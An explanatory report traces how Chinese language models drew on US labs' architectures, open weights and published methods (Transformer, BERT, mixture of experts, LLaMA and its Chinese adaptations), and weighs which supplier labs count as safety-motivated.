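# Which US labs supplied the open weights and published methods that Chinese AI models were built on

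## What can one AI lab take from another, and which labs count as safety-motivated?

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. American companies and universities worked out much of the method for building them, and Chinese labs started behind. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that by December 2025 Chinese labs seemed to have caught up or even pulled ahead, especially in open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and use them to run the model or train it further.

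Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many Chinese labs built on Meta's Llama model "and its architecture", according to Stanford HAI. These are two different kinds of borrowing. A lab that downloads Llama's weights gets the product of Meta's training run, while one that copies only the architecture, meaning the design of the network, still has to train its own model. People who argue about how American a Chinese model is often have different kinds of borrowing in mind.

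People also argue about who supplied the weights and methods. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who feared what advanced AI might do, and Chinese models used some of what these labs published. They also used a great deal of work from Meta, Google and the universities, which published mostly for ordinary commercial or academic reasons.

### How a chat model is made

A lab first chooses an architecture. Nearly every lab picks some version of the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It is a deep stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions in the text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a review written mainly at Renmin University in Beijing, observes that large models have much the same design as small ones but use more weights, text and computation. The design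 is easy to borrow because it is available in papers and often in free code.

A lab can also take another lab's tokenizer, a small program that cuts text into tokens (usually words or parts of words) and gives each one a number. Developers build its vocabulary from strings that are common in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a single Chinese character may be split into two or three tokens, which makes Chinese slower and more expensive to process. A Chinese lab can use a foreign vocabulary unchanged, add Chinese entries to it, or use only the software to build its own.

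The expensive stage is training on text. The weights start out as random numbers. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many billions or trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text well but is unreliable at answering questions. For this stage, a lab can borrow text collections, training software and published advice on settings, or it can start from someone else's finished weights and skip most of the training.

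Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on a smaller, curated dataset of example conversations. These conversations may come from paid staff, a university's public dataset, or another company's chatbot.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a scorer grades them, and training raises the probability of answers like the ones that scored well. When the goal is to produce answers people like, the scorer is usually a second model trained on human choices between pairs of answers, and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be an ordinary program that checks the result. A lab can borrow another lab's algorithm, human comparisons or scoring model.

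Last, the lab has to serve the model to users. Each new token takes another pass through the network, so a popular chatbot needs software that handles many conversations on the same chips at once. Good free software for this exists. Serving a model also lets other labs take from it, since anybody who can send it questions can keep the answers.

### Six kinds of borrowing

Borrowing **weights** saves the most compute. Zhao and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetical operations in training, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. By this rule, training a model with 7 billion weights from scratch on one trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²² operations. A borrower who downloads the trained model and continues training it on 50 billion tokens of Chinese text needs a twentieth of that, and one who only fine-tunes it on 100 million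 tokens of conversation needs a ten-thousandth. The borrower also avoids collecting and cleaning the original text, and the failed runs that came before the good one. Compute mattered a great deal to Chinese labs after October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of the most powerful training chips. But the borrower is stuck with the original model's size and design, and starts with whatever mix of languages it was trained on.

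**Architecture or code** is a model's design without its trained weights. Copying it doesn't reduce the data or main training a lab needs, but it saves experiments because someone else has already found that this arrangement of layers trains stably at a large size. Tools written for the original will also often run the copy with little or no change.

A **published method**, often called a recipe, is a training procedure that its inventors describe well enough for another lab to repeat. RLHF is one. Another is the scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute, so that a lab can experiment on small models before training a large one. Published methods can save a lab a lot of trial and error. Zhao and colleagues say that repeated experiments to test training strategies are very costly because they need so much computation. They also complain that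 the companies keep many details to themselves, including how they collect and clean data. A lab that borrows a recipe usually still has to do most of the data work itself.

**Software** means the general tools for training and running networks, as opposed to the code that defines a particular model. It saves years of engineering and can also save compute, since an efficient program gets more training out of the same chips, but it contributes no data.

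**Another model's outputs** are its answers. Collecting them and using them as training examples is called distillation. This mainly saves data work, because a chatbot writes worked solutions far more cheaply than people do. It cannot simply replace the main training run, since the borrower still needs a capable base model to train on those answers. Outputs are also the only item here that a company may supply unwillingly, and several American labs have accused Chinese labs of taking them in violation of their terms of use.

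The last thing a lab can take is the **bare knowledge that something works**. A lab that sees a rival's product succeed learns which direction to spend money in, even if the rival publishes nothing. Zhao and colleagues counted new preprints with "large language model" in the title or abstract, and found that the average rose from 0.40 a day to 8.58 a day after the release of ChatGPT. The count covers the whole world, and part of the rise reflects wider use of the phrase, but it gives some idea of how many researchers a single demonstration can redirect. This knowledge saves no compute or data on any given run, but it may save a lab from pursuing the wrong idea for years.

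Some of the six are easier to prove than others. Copied weights leave numerical traces, a copied design is visible in a model's configuration files, and labs usually cite the methods they follow. Knowledge alone leaves almost no evidence, so a tally based on citations and weight tests will undercount it.

### Which suppliers count as safety-motivated

A lab counts as safety-motivated here if its founders gave safety as a reason for starting it. The label doesn't mean that the lab later behaved well or that a given paper was about safety.

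Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-motivated lab. Former OpenAI employees founded it, as Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) notes. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. The company says it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. It makes an exception of sorts for RLHF, which makes models more useful and easier to sell but which Anthropic counts as safety research. A safety-motivated lab could therefore pass useful methods to its competitors by publishing what it regarded as safety work.

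OpenAI's founding statement is more hopeful in tone, but it expresses the worry too. OpenAI (2015) wrote that it was hard to picture how much good human-level AI might do, and just as hard to picture how much harm it might do if people built it badly or misused it. The statement also strongly encouraged researchers to publish papers and code, and promised to share any patents with the world, so the founders initially saw open publication as part of a good outcome. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on the day it came out, and in that copy OpenAI wants AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website has "as possible", without "safely".

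OpenAI's Charter was new in April 2018, when Clark (2018) included it in OpenAI's testimony to Congress. In the Charter, OpenAI said it feared a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If any safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and help it instead. OpenAI also expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns.

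DeepMind can also be classed as safety-motivated, but with less confidence than the other two labs because the evidence is thinner. Shane Legg founded the company in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In *From academia to industry*, Legg describes their vision as combining machine learning with neuroscience to create agents with general intelligence, and that summary does not mention danger. The case rests more on what the founders said and did elsewhere. In a 2011 interview, according to TIME, Legg gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He also ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Hassabis joined Google, he got a pledge that the military would never use DeepMind's AI. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that the pledge no longer holds. DeepMind has also called technical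 safety a core element of its research, though this is the company's description of itself.

The remaining suppliers fall into four classes. Meta is a class of its own because it released both the LLaMA weights, from which some Chinese labs trained their models, and the programming library PyTorch. The second class is Google, including Google Brain and Google's other research teams. Google DeepMind credits Brain with the Transformer and the software packages TensorFlow and JAX. The third class is other companies, including Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading models. The fourth is universities and nonprofits, including Stanford, Berkeley and the volunteer research group EleutherAI.

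### The hard cases

DeepMind is based in London, so it is not strictly a US lab, though it has had an American owner since early 2014. Its merger with Google Brain makes classification even harder. In April 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the two would become one unit under Hassabis, and since then it has been easy to credit the older DeepMind with Brain's inventions, especially the Transformer. Zhao and colleagues make the reverse mistake when they attribute the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law to "the Google DeepMind team", which did not exist until the following year. The sensible rule is to credit the unit that did the work at the time, which makes the Transformer Google's and Chinchilla DeepMind's. Work by the merged unit fits neither class well. Counting it as Google's is defensible because Google set up and funds the unit, but it could also reasonably count as DeepMind's because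 a founder of DeepMind runs it.

OpenAI's motives are disputed. Elon Musk, who co-chaired the lab at its founding, sued it and its leaders, accusing them of betraying a shared vision of a nonprofit working for the good of humanity (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*). Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) shows how the mission statement in the lab's tax filings has changed. The versions for 2016 to 2021 mention "safe" AI, those for 2022 and 2023 add that it should benefit humanity "safely", and the 2024 version has neither word. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, takes this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says that only the wording changed, not the goal.

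Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, omits the promise to stop and assist a rival from *Our principles*, but he expects periods when labs must work together on safety before going further. He also calls OpenAI's old nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, "a misplaced worry".

OpenAI still counts as safety-motivated if labs are judged by their stated reasons, and none of this shows what its founders believed in 2015. But anyone who thinks those reasons were insincere or lapsed early should exclude all of OpenAI's contributions from the safety-motivated group. That would change the totals a lot, because OpenAI published far more that other labs could use than Anthropic did.

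Some papers have authors from two labs. The 2017 paper that showed how to train a network from human preferences, a precursor to RLHF for chatbots, came from both OpenAI and DeepMind. Both labs are in the same class, so the joint authorship complicates only a count by lab. Jared Kaplan's contribution to OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper is harder to classify, because he listed affiliations with both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

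Others moved too. Anthropic says several of its future founders developed the scaling laws in 2019, and that this team then led the training of GPT-3, the large model OpenAI announced in 2020. Credit for both belongs to OpenAI, which employed the team and decided what to publish. Crediting Anthropic too would count the same work twice. It would also hide a difference between the two labs, because the founders who wrote those papers under OpenAI's policy of publishing adopted a more restrictive policy at their own company.

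### Main releases and events, 2017 to 2026

- June 2017: Google researchers publish the Transformer.
- October 2018: Google publishes BERT, a Transformer for analysing text, and soon releases its weights.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and holds back the full weights until November.
- January 2020: OpenAI publishes its scaling laws. GPT-3 follows in May.
- March 2022: OpenAI publishes its RLHF recipe for language models, and DeepMind publishes Chinchilla.
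- November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT.
- February 2023: Meta releases LLaMA to researchers.
- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain.
- July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2 under a licence that allows most commercial use.
- August 2023: Alibaba releases the first open weights of its Qwen models.
- November 2023: the Beijing startup 01.AI releases Yi-34B.
- December 2024: DeepSeek releases its V3 model, and in January 2025 the reasoning model R1.
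- August 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- April 2026: OpenAI publishes its new principles.

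## What did Chinese labs take from Google's Transformer and BERT?

Almost every large Chinese language model since 2019 is a version of the Transformer, which Google researchers built for translation in 2017. The best translation systems had been recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token at a time. Many of them also used a mechanism called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept the attention, which can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. The paper's larger model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones.

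### How attention works

For every token, the network computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token in the passage, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and averages the values according to those shares:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

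In the sentence "The dog chased the ball until it burst", a network might update the vector for "it" as follows. To keep the sums short, this example uses only three tokens and a d_k of 4. The query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys for "ball", "dog" and "it" are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding up the results gives scores of 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 makes them 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values for "ball", "dog" and "it" are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (2, 2) respectively, the output is about (6.8, 2.6), so the new vector for "it" consists mostly of information from "ball". In a real model, the vectors come from training.

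Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d_k because they suspected that training with long vectors would go badly otherwise. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With the 64 entries they used, a typical score would be around 8 in size. Softmax then gives nearly all the attention to one token, and small changes to the model's weights hardly affect the result, so the model has little to learn from. Even in the toy example, skipping the division raises the share of "ball" from 0.67 to 0.87.

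Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, because a single head would average different relationships together. The drawback is that long texts require a lot of computation. Every token is scored against every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores.

### BERT and the missing words

The 2017 Transformer has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Each token in the encoder can attend to all the others, while a token in the decoder can attend only to earlier ones, because the later ones don't exist yet when the model is in use. OpenAI used the decoder design for its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google used the encoder design for BERT four months later.

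GPT learned by predicting the next token using only the text to its left. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) argued that this was a serious handicap for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. In "She sat on the bank of the river", a next-token model has to predict "bank" from "She sat on the". BERT replaces "bank" with a blank and fills it in using both "She sat on the" and "of the river".

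To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of those with a blank symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. The mixture was needed because the blank symbol never appears in real use, so a model that had learned to respond only to blanks would be badly prepared. BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text, which was true in half the examples.

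Google made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's GPT for comparison. It averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests, against 75.1 for GPT. Part of that lead may come from BERT's training data, which included Wikipedia as well as the books GPT had used. With masking, the model learns from only about one token in seven. It is also poor at writing, because writing means continuing a text without seeing what comes next. Chatbots are therefore built on GPT's training task, even though BERT did better on the tests of 2018.

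BERT was easy for other labs to reuse. Google released the code and the weights, including a version for Chinese. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone could start from the trained model and reproduce their results in a few hours on a graphics chip.

### Chinese versions of BERT

Google's Chinese BERT treated each character as a token and blanked characters at random, which often made the missing character too easy to guess. For example, anyone who sees the first and last characters of 哈尔滨, the city of Harbin, can fill in the middle one without knowing anything about the sentence. *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), from the search company Baidu, fixed this by blanking entire names and phrases, so that the model had to predict the city from the rest of the text. It kept the Transformer encoder and the fill-in-the-blank task, and set new records on five Chinese language tasks, including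 question answering and sentiment analysis.

Another Chinese model has the same name. Its developers matched names in the text to entries in a knowledge graph (a database of facts about people, places and things) and fed those entries into the network, according to *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

A joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech-recognition company iFlytek built Chinese language models on Google's BERT. *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, by Cui and colleagues, described them in June 2019. When the training procedure picked one character of a word to hide, it hid the whole word. The method came from Google, which had released English models trained this way a few weeks earlier. Because Chinese has no spaces between words, the Harbin group used its own software to find the word boundaries. It started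 from Google's Chinese BERT weights and continued training on Google's chips, with access from a Google research programme. Chinese labs were thus building on American weights almost four years before Meta released LLaMA. The group later trained a larger model from scratch.

### From filling blanks to writing text

In 2021 Chinese labs turned to models that could write. In *GLM*, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University combined BERT's and GPT's training tasks. They cut several stretches out of a text and had the model write each one back token by token. The model could see the surviving text in both directions, as BERT does, but within the missing stretches it could see only what it had already written, as GPT does. They kept the Transformer and BERT's vocabulary, but changed which tokens could attend to which and gave each token two position numbers, one for the location of the gap and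 one for the place inside it. Google's T5 had also filled in missing stretches in 2019, but it used a separate encoder and decoder, while GLM uses a single stack of layers. The Beijing company Zhipu, which grew out of the Tsinghua group, still uses the GLM name.

Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, is closer to GPT than to BERT because it predicts the next token. Its largest version has 200 billion weights. Zeng and colleagues added one unusual layer at the top, whose query comes from the position of the token to be predicted instead of from the last token read. They trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips, using Huawei's software. So by 2021 a Chinese company could replace the American hardware and software used to train a large model, but it still used Google's Transformer architecture.

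WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced in June 2021, used another Google idea, the mixture of experts. Each Transformer layer has a feed-forward block that processes every token separately. A mixture of experts uses many of these blocks in parallel, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more weights than it uses on any one token. Google researchers showed that this worked in large language networks in January 2017, and four years later they published the Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion weights. WuDao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion, ten times as many as GPT-3, but that ratio overstates the difference because GPT-3 uses all its weights on every token.

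The Beijing researchers could copy Google's mixture-of-experts design, but they couldn't use its software. *FastMoE*, a paper by He and colleagues at Tsinghua, explains that the only system able to train such models depended on Google's own chips and software, so the team wrote an open one for ordinary graphics chips.

Mixture-of-experts is probably the most durable of the designs Chinese labs tried in those years. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek has refined the design by making the experts smaller and more numerous, and by adding some that process every token.

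### The parts of a 2023-style model

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers replaced most of the small parts of the 2017 Transformer. A typical 2023 model had nearly all the parts listed below, a combination that Meta's LLaMA had helped make standard.

| Part | What it does | What the 2017 Transformer had | Who invented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | In the feed-forward block, multiplies two transformed copies of the input, so that one controls how much of the other gets through | ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero | Google, 2020 |
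| Multi-query attention | Makes all heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory while the model writes | Separate keys and values for each head | Google, 2019 |
| Grouped-query attention | Makes small groups of heads share keys and values, which loses less quality | Separate keys and values for each head | Google, 2023 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales each vector to a standard size, without first subtracting its average | Layer normalisation, which also subtracts the average | University of Edinburgh, 2019 |
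| Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) | Rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that scores reflect the distance between tokens | Sine and cosine waves added to the input | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 |
| Pre-normalisation | Rescales the input of each block instead of the result, which makes deep networks easier to train | Normalisation after each block | Several groups, 2018 to 2020, including Chinese academics with Microsoft Research Asia |

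The 2017 Transformer computes Norm(x + F(x)) at each step, where x is a token's vector and F is the attention or feed-forward block. Pre-normalisation changes this to x + F(Norm(x)), so x can pass from the bottom of the network to the top without being rescaled, and the training signal can pass back down the same way. OpenAI's GPT-2 also used this order.

Half of the entries in the table come from Google. Noam Shazeer proposed SwiGLU and multi-query attention, co-wrote the Transformer paper, and led the 2017 work on mixtures of experts. He had no theory of why SwiGLU works and credited its success to "divine benevolence". A design like that is worth copying because it could only be found by running experiments.

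Western labs also took methods from China. Meta and other Western labs adopted rotary embeddings, which Chinese researchers developed. The addition of x in the formulas above is a residual connection, which Vaswani and colleagues took from an image-recognition network developed by four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab. DeepMind and Anthropic invented none of the parts in the table, and OpenAI deserves at most part of the credit for pre-normalisation.

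### What the models of 2025 and 2026 have kept

Chinese models in 2025 still used almost the whole list. Alibaba's May 2025 technical report on Qwen3 names grouped-query attention, SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and RMSNorm with pre-normalisation. The main difference in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is that they save memory by compressing the keys and values of all heads into one short vector, a method DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as multi-head latent attention (MLA). In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 still is in structure to GPT-2, from 2019.

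The models of 2026 have changed more. DeepSeek-V4 still uses RMSNorm, as does Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with a small adjustment. DeepSeek-V4 also uses SwiGLU, although DeepSeek's engineers would like a simpler function without exponentials or division, which slow the chips down. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has replaced SwiGLU in Kimi K3 with a function named SiTU, which according to Kimi (2026) gives better control over the size of the signals in the network. Departing from the common design makes a model somewhat less convenient to run. When LMSYS (2026) adapted its serving software for K3, it found that none of its existing code for mixtures of experts worked unmodified.

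Labs disagree most about rotary embeddings. DeepSeek-V4 rotates only the last 64 entries of each query and key. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that Alibaba tested a model with no position information in its full-attention layers. It did about as well as one with rotary embeddings during the main training, but after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning it failed to stop writing much more often, so Alibaba kept the rotations. Moonshot, where rotary embeddings' inventor Su Jianlin now works, dropped them from K3 altogether. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that he knows of no earlier model near the frontier that had done so.

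K3 can do without them because most of its layers no longer use the 2017 attention. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 69 layers of "Kimi Delta Attention" and only 24 of MLA. SGLang explains that the 69 layers read tokens in order, so the model gets its sense of position from them. These layers are recurrent, which is to say that Moonshot has brought back a version of what Google's researchers threw out. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next does the same in three layers out of four, with a closely related method, Gated DeltaNet. Such a layer keeps a table of numbers S of fixed size, however long the text is, and updates it at each token t:

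e = v − (αS)ᵀk, then S_new = αS + βkeᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. The layer first fades its old memory by the factor α and looks up what it already holds under k. It then stores only the error e, the difference between the value it found and v, at a strength set by β. In Kimi's version, each channel of the memory fades at its own rate (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026, *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*).

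Replacing full attention in most layers was meant to save computation on long texts, but Alibaba's team found that it also made the models better. The team trained three test models with 25 billion weights on 480 billion tokens each. The one with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. One that used Gated DeltaNet in three layers out of four averaged 53.8% and scored higher on eight of the nine. These models are small by current standards, and the team cautions that the comparison does not show which component caused which gain.

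Many labs have also changed the layers that still use attention. In September 2025 DeepSeek introduced sparse attention, in which a scoring step that needs little compute selects a limited number of earlier tokens (2,048 in the first version), and the more demanding attention calculation runs only on those. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) lists Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot as having followed with their own versions by October 2026. All of these versions still use Google's attention formula, but they apply it to only a selection of the text.

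DeepSeek still describes its V4 models as Transformers, but the newer parts of Chinese models come from several sources. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed Gated DeltaNet. K3's experts follow a design that Raschka also finds in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Alibaba cites Google DeepMind for the kind of extra embedding layer it added to Qwen, and DeepSeek cites 2025 work by OpenAI for a method that lets an attention head ignore the text when nothing in it is relevant. For image input, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an encoder that DeepSeek trained from scratch, based on the design of Google's Vision Transformer.

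But Chinese labs increasingly borrow from one another. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 layers that use Moonshot's delta attention and 11 that use DeepSeek's attention methods. It also replaces the plain residual connection with DeepSeek's alternative, which carries four parallel streams between layers instead of one.

Ding thinks that giving up full attention was a mistake. He points out that the best closed models began to pull away from open ones around mid-2026, while open labs were moving to sparse attention. The timing fits only loosely, since by his own list Alibaba and Tencent adopted it only in August and Moonshot in October. His main argument is a proof that a two-layer network with full attention can perfectly solve a task on which a sparse one can barely do better than guess. The task is to compute an address from bits scattered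 over the whole text and then look up what is stored there. But the proof applies only when the network is shallow for the number of tokens it selects. Ding also proves that a sparse network with L layers, each selecting k tokens, can solve the task perfectly if k^(L−1) exceeds the length of the lookup table. With 2,048 tokens per layer, three layers are enough for a text of a million tokens, since 2,048² is about 4.2 million. Real models have dozens of layers. Training might still fail to find the solution, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Outsiders also don't know whether the leading closed models use full attention.

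## Which Chinese models were trained from Meta's LLaMA weights?

In 2023 many Chinese developers avoided most of the cost of training by starting from Meta's LLaMA weights. They were mainly university groups, small teams and hobbyists, but also included a property company and some military researchers. The leading Chinese labs mostly used LLaMA's design but not its weights.

### How the weights got out

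Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Anyone could read the paper and the code, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that copies were soon easy to find on file-sharing networks. People in China and elsewhere could then get the weights without Meta's approval.

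LLaMA was a base model, and turning it into an assistant cost very little. At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (*Alpaca*, 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the Stanford team as saying that the training took three hours on eight Nvidia chips and cost under $100, so most of the budget went on OpenAI's outputs.

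Two weeks later, a group led from Berkeley spent about $300 fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the resulting model had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, as judged by GPT-4. A footnote calls the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but developers with a few hundred dollars could now make a chatbot that seemed close to the commercial ones, at least in English.

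In July 2023 Meta dropped most of the restrictions. The Llama 2 licence allowed commercial use, but companies whose services had more than 700 million users had to ask Meta for a separate licence, and the terms of use barred military applications.

### Teaching LLaMA Chinese

The most thorough early conversion came from a team led by Yiming Cui, whose earlier group had continued training Google's Chinese BERT in 2019. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (Cui, Yang and Yao, 2023) found that LLaMA could understand some Chinese but wrote it badly, partly because of its tokenizer. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, of which fewer than a thousand are Chinese characters. The tokenizer breaks any other Chinese character into three or four bytes. The same bytes occur in the characters of other languages, so the model has trouble learning what the Chinese characters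 mean.

The team therefore started by enlarging the vocabulary. They trained a separate Chinese tokenizer with 20,000 entries and merged it with Meta's. About 2,000 entries were in both, so the merged tokenizer has 49,953. A 28-character sample sentence takes 35 tokens with Meta's tokenizer and 16 with the merged one, partly because 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") becomes a single token. The model can therefore write Chinese about twice as fast and fit about twice as much of it into the same context.

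But LLaMA had not been trained on the new tokens. A model stores two tables of numbers, one with a row for each token it can read and one with a row for each token it can write. Cui and colleagues added rows for the new tokens at the end of both tables, so the old tokens kept the rows Meta had trained.

Next they continued LLaMA's pretraining on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, or 120 gigabytes for the "Plus" versions. For the smallest model, they first trained only the input embeddings, so that it could learn the new tokens without changing the rest of the network. They found this extra stage inefficient and skipped it for the other models.

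To save memory they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from Microsoft researchers that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Where a layer used to compute W₀x, it now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ is the frozen matrix, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. If W₀ is square with 4,096 rows, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. The team used a rank of 8 at this stage, so for a matrix of that size, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W₀. The team also trained the vocabulary tables in full, which brought the total to between 2% and 6% of each model's weights. This training produced Chinese LLaMA, a base model.

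In the last step, the team fine-tuned it on two to four million instructions with answers to make a chat model, Chinese Alpaca. These included Stanford's 52,000 examples, in English and in Chinese translation, and many more that the team had collected from ChatGPT.

The team tested its models on C-Eval, a set of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese on 52 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. The original LLaMA-13B scored 29.6% when given five solved examples first. After training on 20 gigabytes of Chinese text it scored 33.7%, and the Plus version, trained on 120 gigabytes, scored 33.3%. Fine-tuning on instructions then raised the Plus version's score to 39.9%, or 41.5% without the solved examples. So the instruction data, much of it generated by OpenAI's models, raised this score more than the Chinese text did.

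### Other models that contain LLaMA weights

Beike, a Chinese property company, built its first BELLE models on BLOOMZ, a version of the multilingual BLOOM model from an international research project. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models* (2023) explains that Beike chose BLOOMZ because LLaMA was not designed for Chinese. Soon afterwards the company tried LLaMA as well. In *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese*, Ji, Gong and colleagues (2023) enlarged LLaMA's vocabulary to 79,458 entries and trained the model on 3.4 billion Chinese words, updating only the token embeddings. The larger vocabulary shortened an average line of Chinese text from 733 tokens to 291.

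ChatGPT graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on the same data, the version with extra Chinese scored 0.670 and plain LLaMA scored 0.652. Adding half a million examples written by ChatGPT raised the score to 0.762, though Ji and colleagues warn that these examples resembled the test questions. ChatGPT's own answers scored 0.824.

A larger vocabulary may save computation without improving the model. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) tested the method on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. The new vocabulary cut the number of tokens by about a third, but scores did not improve in either Chinese or English.

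Chinese-Vicuna was a much cheaper conversion. Its developers changed about 0.1% of LLaMA's weights, using nearly 700,000 instruction examples and four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards. Fan, Lu and Tian (2025) report in *Chinese-Vicuna* that training took two and a half days for the 7-billion-parameter model and four days for the 13-billion one. They judge their chat model comparable to ChatGPT on Chinese tasks, but in their own sample conversation, when a user asks how to make pizza, it calls pizza a traditional Chinese dish and recommends boiling the toppings in a pan with soy sauce.

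OpenLMLab made Open-Chinese-LLaMA by retraining all the weights of LLaMA-7B on Chinese text. Meta's licence did not let OpenLMLab pass on the original weights, so it released a patch that works only on top of Meta's files. The retraining raised the model's score on a test of Chinese idioms from 25.9% to 71.5%, but lowered its score on PIQA, an English test of everyday physical knowledge, from 79.8% to 77.3%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Fudan University and ByteDance, used Open-Chinese-LLaMA for its Chinese experiments and the original LLaMA-7B for its English ones.

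Many more Chinese models were based on LLaMA. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models*, an August 2023 survey, lists Linly, Panda and the medical model BenTsao among them.

Some Chinese derivatives of that period were not based on Meta's models. Fudan built MOSS by further training CodeGen, a model from the American software company Salesforce. *An Empirical Study of Instruction-tuning Large Language Models in Chinese* (2023) found that BLOOM was the best of the open base models on one Chinese test, and attributed this to the large amount of Chinese in BLOOM's training data.

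### ChatBIT, the military chatbot

Six Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), fine-tuned a Llama model to answer questions about military intelligence and called it ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024) first reported this for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The model became a political issue in Washington in late 2024.

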